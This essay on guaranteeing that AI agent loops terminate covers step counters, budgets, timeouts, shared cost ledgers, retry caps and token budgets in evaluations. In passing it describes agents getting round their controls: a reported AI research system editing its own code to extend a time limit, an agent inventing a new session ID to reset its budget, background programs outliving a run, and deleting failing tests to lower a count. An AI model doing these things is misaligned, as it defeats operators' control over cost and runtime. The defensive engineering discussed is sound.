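The simplest ranking function for an agent is the number of steps it has left. The scaffold lowers this number by one each round and stops at zero, so the proof doesn't depend on the task or the model's behaviour.

*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) proves this formally. The paper defines a small programming language for agents, in which a loop carries a number n that drops by 1 each round. At n = 0 the loop returns whatever it has. If a loop with at most n − 1 rounds always ends, a loop with at most n rounds ends too, because it adds only one round. An agent with a maximum of 20 steps therefore ends within 20 iterations, even if it never calls the tool that marks the task as finished. Liu calls the result in that case a "forced truncation". Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the theorems.

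The proof assumes that every model call and tool call ends. It covers only temperature zero, which is greedy decoding, the setting where endless text was most common. The theorem therefore also needs a limit on the length of each reply. The assumption would also fail if a tool call ran a test that hangs.

Another condition is that each round continues the loop at most once. If every step could start two sub-agents, each with one step fewer than its parent, a limit of 20 would still force the system to stop, but it would allow 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575 steps instead of 20.

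Liu also derives a cost limit by multiplying the number of steps by the highest price of a call. With 20 steps and calls at $0.01 each, the limit is $0.20. The formula counts one paid call per step, but a step in the paper contains both a model call and a tool call. If each tool call also costs $0.01, the limit should be $0.40.

A proof about a configuration file may not hold for the agent, because many projects define part of the agent's behaviour in Python. Liu built a tool that looks for structural errors, such as a missing exit, and applied it to 835 configurations from GitHub. It found 94.1% of them incomplete. But when the tool read only the configuration files, an estimated 54% of its warnings were correct. When it also read the Python code, this rose to between 96% and 100% on smaller samples.

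### Why "making progress" is not enough

Developers who expect an agent to stop because it gets closer to its goal with every step can't prove this from the model's own progress reports. Nothing prevents the model from writing "80% complete" a thousand times or going back to 60%.

The number of failing tests is a better measure because a test runner produces it. But the number can rise if an edit breaks a test, and an agent whose edits are as likely to break a test as to repair one has no upper limit on its running time. For the count to be a ranking function, the scaffold has to make it fall. It could do this by storing the lowest count so far and undoing any edit that doesn't lower it.

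Even then, the agent could go on forever proposing edits that leave the stored count unchanged, so the scaffold also needs a limit on consecutive failed edits. If the agent starts with ten failing tests and stops after five failed edits in a row, it makes at most 50 edits. The pair (stored count, attempts left) falls with each edit.

This proof depends only on numbers that the scaffold stores, so it holds even if the tests are unreliable. It also doesn't show that the agent has done anything useful, since an agent with permission to delete failing tests can lower the count that way. As with a step counter, the proof requires each edit and each test run to end.

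### Taking control of the loop away from the model

Another way to get a falling quantity is to let ordinary code divide up the work. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) does this for documents too long for the context window. It starts from recursive language models, which store the document outside the window and write programs to search it, split it and call themselves on the parts. Their loop ends when the model decides it has finished, so the loop isn't guaranteed to end.

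In this version, the model chooses the type of task from a menu, and fixed code does the splitting. If the text is longer than a set threshold, the code divides it into k equal parts and applies the same rule to each part. Once a part is short enough, the model reads it, and the code combines the answers.

The quantity that decreases is the length of the parts. With k = 2 and a threshold of 100,000 tokens, a document of 800,000 tokens becomes two parts of 400,000, then four of 200,000, then eight of 100,000. The system makes eight model calls to read them and one to choose the task type. Roy and colleagues give the general number of calls as kᵈ + 1, where d is the number of rounds of splitting, here three.

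This number doesn't fit all of Roy and colleagues' own designs, although they describe it as exact. Some plans discard irrelevant parts before the model reads them, which lowers the number, and the plan for summaries adds a call to combine the results. These changes don't prevent the system from stopping as long as every call ends. Roy and colleagues explicitly assume that every call does, since they require the model to halt in bounded time on any input that fits its context window.

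Removing the open loop didn't usually reduce accuracy. The restricted system was more accurate than the ordinary recursive one in 29 of 36 comparisons across nine models and four kinds of task, and 3.3 to 4.1 times as fast. The tasks suited the method because the researchers could specify in advance how to split each kind of problem and combine the answers. A coding agent that has to find out what is wrong before it can plan a repair is harder to restrict this way.

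### Loops that stop only with probability one

In a generate-and-verify loop, a model proposes a solution, a program checks it, and the model tries again if the check fails. A failed attempt doesn't have to reduce any quantity, so a proof that the loop stops needs an assumption about the chance of success.

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, model such a loop for software verification. A solution has to pass four stages in order, from writing the code to proving it correct. Each attempt passes the current stage with the same probability δ, whatever happened before. After a failure, the loop tries the same stage again. If δ is greater than zero, the loop stops with probability one. Each stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so all four take an average of 4/δ, or 8 when δ = 0.5.

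The figure 4/δ is the average number of attempts, although Dantas and colleagues describe it as a "worst-case ceiling". With δ = 0.5, the average is eight, and about 36% of runs need more. The paper's formula for very long runs also underestimates how often they occur. It puts the chance of needing more than 20 attempts at no more than about 8 in a million, but under the paper's own assumptions the chance is about 1 in 776. This is because a run needs four successes, and the formula decays as if one were enough. A time limit based on the formula would cut off far more runs than expected.

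The paper's 90,000 trials are simulations that draw random numbers from the distribution the theorem assumes, so they confirm the arithmetic for the average but don't test whether real models behave this way. Real attempts are often not independent, since a model may make the same mistake each time, and with greedy decoding and an unchanged prompt it repeats the failed attempt.

A success rate from a benchmark is also a poor estimate of δ. If a model solves half of a set of problems at the first attempt, each problem may have a 50% chance of success, or half of them may be easy and the other half impossible for that model. In the second case, half of the loops never stop. Similarly, if the user asks for a proof that a program is correct, but the program contains a bug the model isn't allowed to fix, δ is zero at the last stage and the loop runs until something else ends it.

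## Placing a budget so that it covers the whole run

A step counter guarantees that a single loop ends, as long as every call inside it ends. A whole run also contains retries, sub-agents and tools, and it may start programs that the scaffold has no information about. A budget guarantees that the whole run ends if it meets these conditions:

- A counter starts at a fixed number N.
- The counter falls by at least one before every costly operation, and no operation can start once it has reached zero.
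- Nothing the model produces can raise the counter.
- Every single operation ends in finite time.

Each model call, tool call or retry counts as one operation. The run can start at most N operations, and each one ends, so the run ends too, provided the ordinary code between them also ends. A developer can usually confirm that by reading the code. If no operation can take longer than 60 seconds and they run one at a time, a limit of 500 operations caps their total time at 30,000 seconds, or eight hours and 20 minutes.

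Each of these conditions can fail in a system that appears to have a limit.

### Limits that don't hold

The limit a developer sets isn't always the one that applies. *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, by rkauf, describes a LangGraph application whose code set a limit of 100. The setting worked locally, but the hosted version still stopped at the default of 25, and an environment variable that should have changed the default didn't help. This override made runs too short, but the same kind of override could also replace a low limit with a high one. A developer can check which limit applies by replacing the model with a stub that always requests another tool, then counting the calls before the run stops.

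A run can exceed its budget if the system counts each operation only after it finishes. LiteLLM is a proxy that forwards an application's requests to model providers and can reject them. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* gives an example with a limit of 25 model calls and $5 per session. The proxy checks the session's spending against the $5 limit before each call but adds the call's cost only after the call succeeds, which is why the sample error message shows spending of $5.0032. That overshoot is harmless, but parallel calls can exceed the limit by much more. If 20 sub-agents each request a $0.50 call at the same time when the session has spent $4.99, all 20 pass the check and the total reaches $14.99.

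This dollar budget also doesn't cover retries of failed calls, because a failed call adds nothing to the total. The separate limit of 25 calls covers them, since it counts failed calls too.

To prevent the overshoot, the code can charge each call's maximum cost to the budget before making the call. Microsoft does this in TokenOps, an open-source tool for controlling the cost of agent runs, which it described in August 2026. The code can calculate the maximum by estimating the input tokens and capping the output tokens. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a call with 10,000 input tokens and at most 4,000 output tokens costs no more than $0.06. If the run has only $0.05 left, the code can reject the call or cap its output at 3,000 tokens. After the call, it records the actual cost.

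Returning the unused part of the charge is safe only if every call still costs something. An operator who runs a model on their own machines might set its price to zero, and a dollar budget would then never fall. With a minimum charge of $0.001 per call, a $2 budget allows at most 2,000 calls.

An agent that can edit files may be able to change its own limit. In 2024, developers reported that their AI research system had edited its own code to extend a time limit. The counter and its settings should therefore be kept where the agent has no write permission.

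An agent may also get a larger budget without changing the counter. LiteLLM identifies a session by an ID that the caller sends with each request. It can reject requests that have no ID, but an agent that sends its own requests could make up a new ID and start again with a full budget. The scaffold should attach the ID and keep the access key out of the agent's reach.

LiteLLM's session counters also expire after an hour by default. If the hour runs from the first call, an agent limited to 25 calls and $5 can make 600 calls a day under the same identifier and spend about $120. For runs longer than an hour, an operator has to raise the expiry time as well as set the limit.

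The last condition, that every operation ends, usually requires a timeout, which stops an operation after a set time. *Running agents*, OpenAI's guide to its Agents SDK for Python, describes an error for tools that exceed their configured timeout, so the developer has to set the timeout. LangGraph added timeouts for individual nodes in version 1.2.0, released on 12 May 2026, according to Jeong's *LangGraph 1.2 Deep Dive*.

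A timeout on each attempt limits the total time for an operation only if the number of attempts is also limited. Temporal is a system that keeps long-running programs going through crashes. An example in Temporal's *LangGraph integration* allows 30 seconds per attempt and at most three attempts, so an operation can take up to 90 seconds plus any pauses between attempts. When Pydantic's agent framework runs on Temporal with the default settings, each operation has a 60-second timeout.

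### What steps, tokens and time leave out

A step limit doesn't limit time. If a tool call never returns, the scaffold never reaches the next step, so a counter with 40 steps left stays at 40.

It limits tokens only loosely, because each model call usually resends the whole history. Suppose every step adds 2,000 tokens. The first call sends 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the hundredth 200,000. The total is

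2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million input tokens,

although the history itself contains only 200,000. Doubling the number of steps to 200 roughly quadruples the total, to 40.2 million. The context window does put a ceiling on this growth. With a window of 200,000 tokens, 100 calls can process at most 20 million.

A token budget doesn't limit how long a run can wait, because an agent uses no tokens while it waits for a job on a server, a person's approval or another agent's result. Calls that fail before they reach the model use no tokens either, so a loop that keeps retrying them can run forever without exceeding the budget. If the scaffold adds up tokens only between calls, it also can't stop an endless reply, so it needs a cap on the length of each reply, which the code applies during generation.

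A time limit covers all these cases, but only if something outside the run can interrupt it. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi asked LangChain's forum how to stop an agent cleanly. The reply suggests, among other things, code that checks the clock before each model call and ends the run once 30 seconds have passed. If a tool hangs after five seconds, there is no next model call, so the code never checks the clock again and the limit has no effect. A separate process with its own timer would still end the run.

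Time limits also cut runs off at different points on different machines. At 29 milliseconds per token, ten minutes is enough for about 20,700 tokens. A machine half as fast would produce about 10,300 in that time, so a task that needs 15,000 tokens would finish on the first machine but not the second. Step and token limits don't depend on speed, which makes them better for comparing models or reproducing a failure.

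Bernstein, an open-source tool for running coding agents, derives its default turn limit partly from a time limit. According to its *Explicit max_turns on task create*, the default depends on the task's complexity and timeout and on the model's speed, so a fast model gets more turns than a slow one in the same time. For a benchmark, the caller can set an exact number instead.

The table shows which problems each limit stops.

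| Limit | Tool that never returns | Reply that never ends | Retries that use no tokens | Growing history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | No | No | Only if each attempt counts as a step | Loosely |
| Tokens | No | Yes, with a cap on each reply | No | Yes |
| Time, with an outside timer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Loosely |

Therefore, only a time limit with an outside timer stops all four. But a fast agent can spend a lot of money in ten minutes, so most systems also need a token or dollar limit.

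### Nested limits and shared counters

A run can be very large even if every agent stays within its own modest limit. Suppose the main agent may take 50 steps with up to four tool calls each, and every tool call starts a sub-agent that may also take 50 steps. The main agent can make 50 model calls and start 50 × 4 = 200 sub-agents, which can make 200 × 50 = 10,000 more calls. That is 10,050 model calls in total, or 30,150 attempts if the code may try each call three times. If the sub-agents could start agents of their own in the same way, they could add 40,000 agents and two million model calls.

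With one shared counter, the maximum number of model calls doesn't depend on the number of agents. If the counter starts at 500 and falls by one before every attempted model call by any agent, the whole run can include at most 500 attempts. Tool calls need a counter too, because one reply can request many of them.

A shared counter doesn't divide the budget sensibly. Ten sub-agents that take 50 steps each would use nearly all of it, and the main agent might have no calls left to write its answer. The scaffold can keep the individual limits alongside the shared one and reserve a few calls for the main agent.

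All the processes in a run also have to share one counter. Microsoft's developers tested TokenOps on a research agent that passed its findings to a summarising agent in a separate process. The run had a budget of $2, but each process kept its own count in memory and started from zero. Together, the two agents could spend $4 without failing a budget check. The system had passed all its tests. The developers fixed the fault by moving the count into one ledger that both processes read and write.

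Even with one ledger, agents that check it at the same moment can exceed the budget. If one call is left and ten agents read the counter before any lowers it, all ten calls go ahead. The code can prevent this by checking and lowering the counter in a single operation that no other process can interrupt, which many databases support. The main argument against strict checking is that it is slower. By default, TokenOps reads a local copy of the count and updates the shared ledger just after each call, because reading the ledger first would add a network round trip. The local copy can be out of date, so a run may go somewhat over its cap.

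Microsoft reports that TokenOps reduced the average cost of a run from $0.068 to $0.014 in 27 trials, and that the number of runs that succeeded within the cap rose from 18 to 26. The effect of the shared ledger alone is hard to judge from these figures, because TokenOps also switches to cheaper models and shortens prompts when spending nears the cap. The comparison runs also had no enforced cap, so a run could solve its task and still not count as a success because it cost too much.

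### Counting by run instead of by month

The usual spending control is a monthly cap on an access key or a team. Microsoft argues that such a cap can't stop a runaway agent in time, because it acts on a total that becomes known only after the money has been spent. Even if the total updated instantly, an agent spending $40 an hour could run for up to 75 hours before it reached a $3,000 monthly cap. A $5 limit on the run would stop it after seven and a half minutes. When the monthly cap takes effect, it also blocks every other run that uses the same key.

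A limit on each run requires a record of which calls belong to which run. The scaffold gives the run an identifier at the start and passes it to every sub-agent and service, and the code that makes the model calls adds each cost to that run's total. The record also shows afterwards which agents and calls incurred the cost. A proxy that counts only by access key can't total the cost of each run if many runs share a key or one run uses several.

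Microsoft's comparison of existing tools lists LiteLLM's budgets as applying to projects and users, but LiteLLM's session limits can also cover a whole run if every call in the run has the same identifier. A monthly cap is still worth having because it covers calls that nobody assigned to a run.

### Work that outlives the counter

Programs that an agent starts can keep running after the run has ended and its counter is gone, as did the two endless programs that the agent Ash started for Shapira and colleagues. A scaffold can prevent this by running the agent and everything it starts in a container, an isolated environment that the operating system can shut down as a whole. A background program that has the access key can also bypass the scaffold's counter by calling the model directly. A proxy that holds the key and counts every call prevents this.

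A restart can reset the step counter. Suppose a scaffold has a limit of 50 steps and crashes after every 40. If another program restarts it from its saved history but the counter was only in memory, the run gets 50 new steps each time and never reaches its limit. Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration* lets agents survive such restarts without losing their state or repeating finished model calls. But if that state doesn't include the counter, the agent can keep running past its budget.

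People also restart runs on purpose. The reply to nirgi shows how to catch the error that LangGraph raises at a limit of 50 and continue from the last saved point with a limit of 200. Doing this once raises the total to a new fixed number. Code that does it after every such error keeps refilling the budget, as Albergotti's automatic payments did, so it needs its own limit.

Scheduled jobs need a count that passes from each job to the next. Bubble, a platform for building web applications, terminates any automated workflow that exceeds a maximum depth. Its *Infinite recursion protection* defines depth as the number of consecutive times that workflows have scheduled themselves or one another. An agent's scheduler could apply the same limit by storing each new job's depth as its parent's depth plus one.

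A depth limit alone still allows a very large number of jobs, as with sub-agents that can each start two more, so the scheduler should also keep a shared total. Both counts are lost if the chain passes through something that doesn't carry them. For example, an agent's chat message or commit looks like a new outside event to the next agent, unless the sending program attaches the run's identifier and the receiving program checks for it.

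### Default limits in agent frameworks

Many frameworks have a default limit, but the numbers aren't comparable because they count different things.

| Framework | Default limit | What it counts | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (July 2026) | 25 | Supersteps | Raises `GraphRecursionError` |
| OpenAI Agents SDK for JavaScript (May 2026) | 10 | Model calls, each with its tool calls | Throws `MaxTurnsExceededError` |

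LangGraph's figure comes from LangChain's reference page *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*, and OpenAI's comes from the JavaScript version of its *Running agents*. Hou and colleagues also list CrewAI's `max_iter` and AutoGen's `max_turns`, which similarly limit iterations and turns.

A superstep is one round of LangGraph's scheduler. A model call takes one superstep, and so does a round of tool calls, however many tools run in parallel. This is why nirgi saw a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls finish under a limit of 50 supersteps. According to the reply, the run took an estimated 33 to 35.

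In a simple agent, each model call uses two supersteps, so the default limit of 25 allows 12 calls, close to OpenAI's default of 10. But developers can add hooks, pieces of code that run before or after each model call, and some kinds use a superstep too. With one such hook before and one after every model call, each call uses four supersteps, and the default allows only six calls. Adding a logging hook can therefore make an agent fail on tasks it used to finish.

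The default may also differ within one family of tools. LangChain's `create_agent` function builds agents that run on LangGraph, but it has its own recursion limit setting, which changed in March 2026 according to the release notes for LangChain 1.2.14. A developer who uses it can't assume that the default is 25.

Neither default covers the work inside a sub-agent. OpenAI's *Runner* reference page for the Python version defines a turn as one model call plus any tool calls it leads to. If one of those tools is an agent, its entire run counts as part of a single turn of the outer agent. A handoff instead passes the task to another agent inside the same loop, where the same limit still applies. Two systems with the same agents and the same `max_turns` can therefore have very different maximum costs, depending on whether the agents hand tasks over or call each other as tools.

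When a run reaches its limit, both frameworks end it with an error by default, so the caller may receive nothing from the work already done. The user who posted *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution* on OpenAI's forum couldn't retrieve the final output or the last tool result, and got the same error when they tried again. OpenAI's Python guide describes a handler that returns a prepared reply instead of the error. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* explains how a LangGraph workflow can read how many steps remain and return its current state before the error occurs.

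For this error, LangChain's troubleshooting page advises looking for a cycle if the workflow shouldn't need many rounds, and passing a higher limit, 1,000 in its example, if the workflow is complex. If a developer sets that limit when the agent is stuck, the agent can make 500 model calls instead of 12. With 2,000 new tokens per step and a window large enough to hold them, that comes to about 250 million input tokens instead of 156,000.

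## Choosing the size of a budget

A small budget cuts off runs that would have succeeded, while a large one wastes more time and computation on runs that will fail anyway. No size avoids both losses, because nobody can tell for certain whether a run in progress will succeed. But an operator can measure how long past successes and failures took, and stop raising the budget when the extra successes no longer justify the extra time and computation.

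### How many retries to allow

Suppose a system attempts each task until a checker accepts the result. For 90% of tasks, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The model cannot solve the remaining 10%. Without a cap, the system never stops attempting an unsolvable task, so the average number of attempts per task is infinite, even though solvable tasks take only 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 attempts on average.

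With a cap of 10, a solvable task takes an average of (1 − 0.7¹⁰)/0.3 ≈ 3.24 attempts, and an impossible one takes all 10. The average over all tasks is

0.9 × 3.24 + 0.1 × 10 ≈ 2.9 + 1.0 = 3.9 attempts.

A solvable task fails ten times in a row with probability 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%, so the system gives up on 0.9 × 2.8% ≈ 2.5% of all tasks although it could have solved them.

| Cap | Average attempts per task | Of these, on impossible tasks | Solvable but lost (share of all tasks) |
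|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 30.9% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 15.1% |
| 10 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.07% |

Raising the cap from 5 to 10 attempts requires about 7 more attempts for each additional task solved. Raising it from 10 to 20 requires about 44, because most tasks that have failed ten times are impossible. The first attempt at a task has a 27% chance of success. That chance falls to 18% after five failures and 6% after ten.

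Another attempt is worth making as long as its chance of success, multiplied by the value of a solved task, exceeds its cost. The best cap is 9 attempts if a solved task is worth ten times the cost of an attempt, and 14 if it is worth fifty times the cost, so a rough estimate of the value is good enough here.

### When attempts are not independent

Real tasks don't divide neatly into impossible ones and equally hard ones. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, runs each of its tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

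Such differences make a cap lose more tasks than it would if every solvable task had the average success rate. Suppose half of the solvable tasks succeed with probability 0.5 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.1. The average is still 0.3, but a cap of 10 attempts now loses 15.7% of all tasks instead of 2.5%, almost all of them from the harder half. The operator would have to allow 28 attempts to bring the loss back to about 2.5%.

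Attempts also influence each other if the model can see its earlier ones, because it may learn from them or repeat the same mistake. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers per run and counted how many it took to reach 90% of the total improvement over the first. Independent attempts with a success rate of 0.3 would take eight. Three or four were enough on research mathematics, medical questions and software repairs, while a set of expert questions called Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13. Command-line tasks took five if the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 14 if it wasn't.

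An operator therefore can't calculate a good retry cap from a first-attempt success rate, but can determine one directly from logs that record which attempt produced each success.

### Reading a budget from past runs

The same method works for tokens. The operator runs a sample of tasks with a generous budget and records how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. The success rate under any smaller budget T is then

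(runs that succeeded within T tokens) / (all runs).

McFadyen and colleagues built their curves this way, using one set of long runs to show the effect of every smaller budget. The method assumes that the agent would have behaved the same under a smaller budget, which may not be true if the agent is told how much of its budget is left.

Suppose 100 runs each have a budget of 10 million tokens. Of these, 57 succeed within 4 million tokens, three succeed at 6 million, and 40 use the full budget without succeeding. A budget of 4 million would save 6 million tokens on each of the 40 failed runs and 2 million on each of the three late successes, or 246 million tokens. It would also lose those three successes, so the smaller budget is better if a success is worth less than 82 million tokens. We can't tell from the logs how many of the 40 would have succeeded after 10 million tokens.

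Another measure is cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), credits the measure to the security company Irregular. Cost per success is high for very small budgets, because hardly any run can finish, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that would fail anyway. AISI suggests looking for the budget between these extremes where it is lowest.

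That point minimizes the resources used per success, but it ignores the value of the tasks left undone. In the retry example, a cap of 1 takes 3.7 attempts per success and a cap of 10 takes 4.5, but the cap of 1 leaves 73% of tasks unsolved. Resources per success is a good guide when there are always more tasks to try, but a poor one when each task matters.

### How success grows with the budget

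AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt at hacking tasks, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only with a budget above 10 million. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. Raising the budget from 5 to 10 million tokens therefore improves the success rate about as much as raising it from 25 to 50 million, but the second increase costs up to five times as much. The long runs were still affordable, at about $10 on average and always less than $60.

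McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five other benchmarks. They compared the budget that published evaluations usually allow with a much larger one. The table shows the average gain in percentage points and the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, which is calculated from that average.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase | Still rising at the tested budget |
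|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | Mostly newer models |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | All six models |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | A few models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | Some models |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |

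McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if its slope over the last doubling of the budget is less than one percentage point per tenfold increase, which means the doubling added less than 0.3 points. By this test, all ten models that AISI had tried on its hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

They conclude that raising budgets beyond the usual level would improve TerminalBench scores little. But an increase from 7.3 to 10 million is less than half a doubling, and TerminalBench scores rose about as much per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath scores did. Both rates are rough, since the gains varied widely between models and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

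These curves suit a system that can check its answers, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission of runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

A curve can also flatten because the agent stops before reaching the cap. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro difficult web-research questions and capped the number of calls to each tool. With caps of 10, 30 and 100, it answered 10.3%, 10.5% and 12.6% of the questions correctly and averaged 7.9, 13.8 and 14.2 searches. Most runs under the highest cap therefore ended long before reaching it. Raising that cap further would have added little to the cost, and probably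 little to the accuracy, unless something also made the agent search for longer.

### One long run or several short ones

An operator can also divide a budget among several independent runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that used the whole budget with ten runs that each used a tenth, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. Splitting raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%.

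Splitting a budget into several short runs helps only if each run is long enough to finish. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs did better than one only when the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens, or at least 2.3 million per run. On Humanity's Last Exam, about 22,000 tokens per run was enough. The newest models gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

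Sources may disagree about whether success rates level off as budgets grow partly because some budgets are spent on one attempt and others are split among several. The blogger joelbkr observes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that the success rate of a single attempt usually levels off, but a series of shorter independent attempts can keep adding successes. A system can use these added successes only if a test or another checker can identify the correct result.

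### Why a fixed cap goes out of date

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled human needs, for each of 289 software and hacking tasks. The relationship is a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a human ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's rounded examples rise faster, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. The power law is therefore more reliable as evidence that longer tasks need more tokens than as a way to predict the budget for a particular task.

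A fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that only new models can do. *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on narrower hacking tasks that would take a human about two hours. With 50 million tokens, that task length rises to about 14 hours. The length also grew about 60% faster from model to model under the larger budget, so tests with the smaller one understated progress.

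Operators can use the speed of that progress to decide how often to review a cap. METR (2026) estimates that the length of software tasks the best models complete half the time has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days since 2024. These rates equal growth by a factor of 7 to 17 per year, though they may have shifted slightly because METR corrected an error in its method in March 2026. With AISI's exponents, an operator who always gives agents the longest tasks they can handle would need to raise the token cap by a factor of about 4 to 17 each year.

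If the tasks stay the same, it may be possible to lower the cap for newer models. Newer models used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve in four of the six benchmarks for which McFadyen and colleagues measured this.

Evaluators sometimes keep an old cap on purpose. AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens because, with a higher limit, models solved so many of its tasks that it could no longer estimate the task length at which they start to fail. Such a cap allows comparisons between models, but the scores understate what the models can do with more tokens.

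### When a cut-off run counts as a failure

When a test scores every unfinished run as a failure, a small budget can make a capable model look weak. The best-known dispute about this followed *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple. The paper tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and found that accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size.

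One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Lawsen (2025) calculates in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that each written move takes about 10 tokens. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, and 13 need 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens. No model could have written out the 13-disk solution within the limit, even if it could work out every move.

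But the models failed much earlier. With eight disks, the move list takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and argues that the models chose to stop writing. Choosing to stop explains a short answer but not an illegal move near the start.

Two other experiments reduced the role of the limit. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and the model still began to fail at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) set a budget of 30,000 tokens for the same puzzle, and no answer reached that limit.

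Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. The models evidently knew the method. When Shojaee and colleagues put it in the prompt, models still failed at about the same puzzle size, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out a long sequence of moves by hand.

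The objection to a second puzzle, River Crossing, was stronger. In this puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The original test included versions with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution, and counted every answer to them as a failure. When given only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, although it struggled with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three.

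The revised Apple paper leaves out Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. It still finds that reasoning models from the first half of 2025, working without tools, made mistakes in long move lists well before they ran out of tokens. Token budgets don't explain those mistakes, but they would have explained the results for larger stacks regardless of the models' ability.

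An evaluator can avoid this confusion by recording why each run ended. METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how runs ended on TerminalBench when models were told whether their answers were correct. Of these runs, 65.8% succeeded, 21.0% ended after the model repeated an answer, and 13.2% ran out of tokens. A larger token budget with the same rule against repetition would therefore give a success rate between 65.8% and 79.0%.

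### Stopping when the work stops changing

A fixed cap stops an agent regardless of what it has produced. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tests a rule based on the agent's output, in a system where one model drafts an answer and another criticises it. After each round, a small separate model turns the draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two drafts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is close to zero when the drafts mean nearly the same thing. The loop stops when the distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row, or after six rounds at the latest.

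For one question, the distances between successive drafts were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007. The last two were below the threshold, so the loop stopped after the fourth draft.

On 60 test questions, Shrivastava compared this rule with always running six rounds. A language model scored the quality of the answers from 0 to 1, and six rounds scored 0.670.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Change in tokens | Change in quality |
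|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts stop changing | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Also stop when the judge's score stops rising or the critic approves | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Critic approves the draft | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always one round | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |

The small loss of quality could be due to chance, but the scores were too noisy to rule out a loss of more than 0.02. The version with the judge stopped sooner than the version without it, but it cost more than any other rule because it needed a judgement in every round.

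The 38% saving is relative to six rounds. A fixed cap of four would have saved about as much, and a single round saved the most and gave the best results. Shrivastava points out that the questions were short and that one draft often answered them. The study also used only one small 8-billion-parameter model to write, criticise and judge. A rule based on how much the drafts change may be more useful for long documents, where some drafts need many more rounds than others.

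The rule in the third row never stopped a run because it required the critic's approval, which the critic never gave. Every run continued to the hard cap of six rounds. Stopping when the distance between drafts falls below a threshold doesn't guarantee a stop either. The distance fell on average, but it fell at every step in only about 5% of runs. If the critic keeps asking for a paragraph to be added and then removed, the distance can stay above the threshold forever. Shrivastava's proof that the loop ends uses only the round counter and, like the other proofs about counters, assumes that every call ends.

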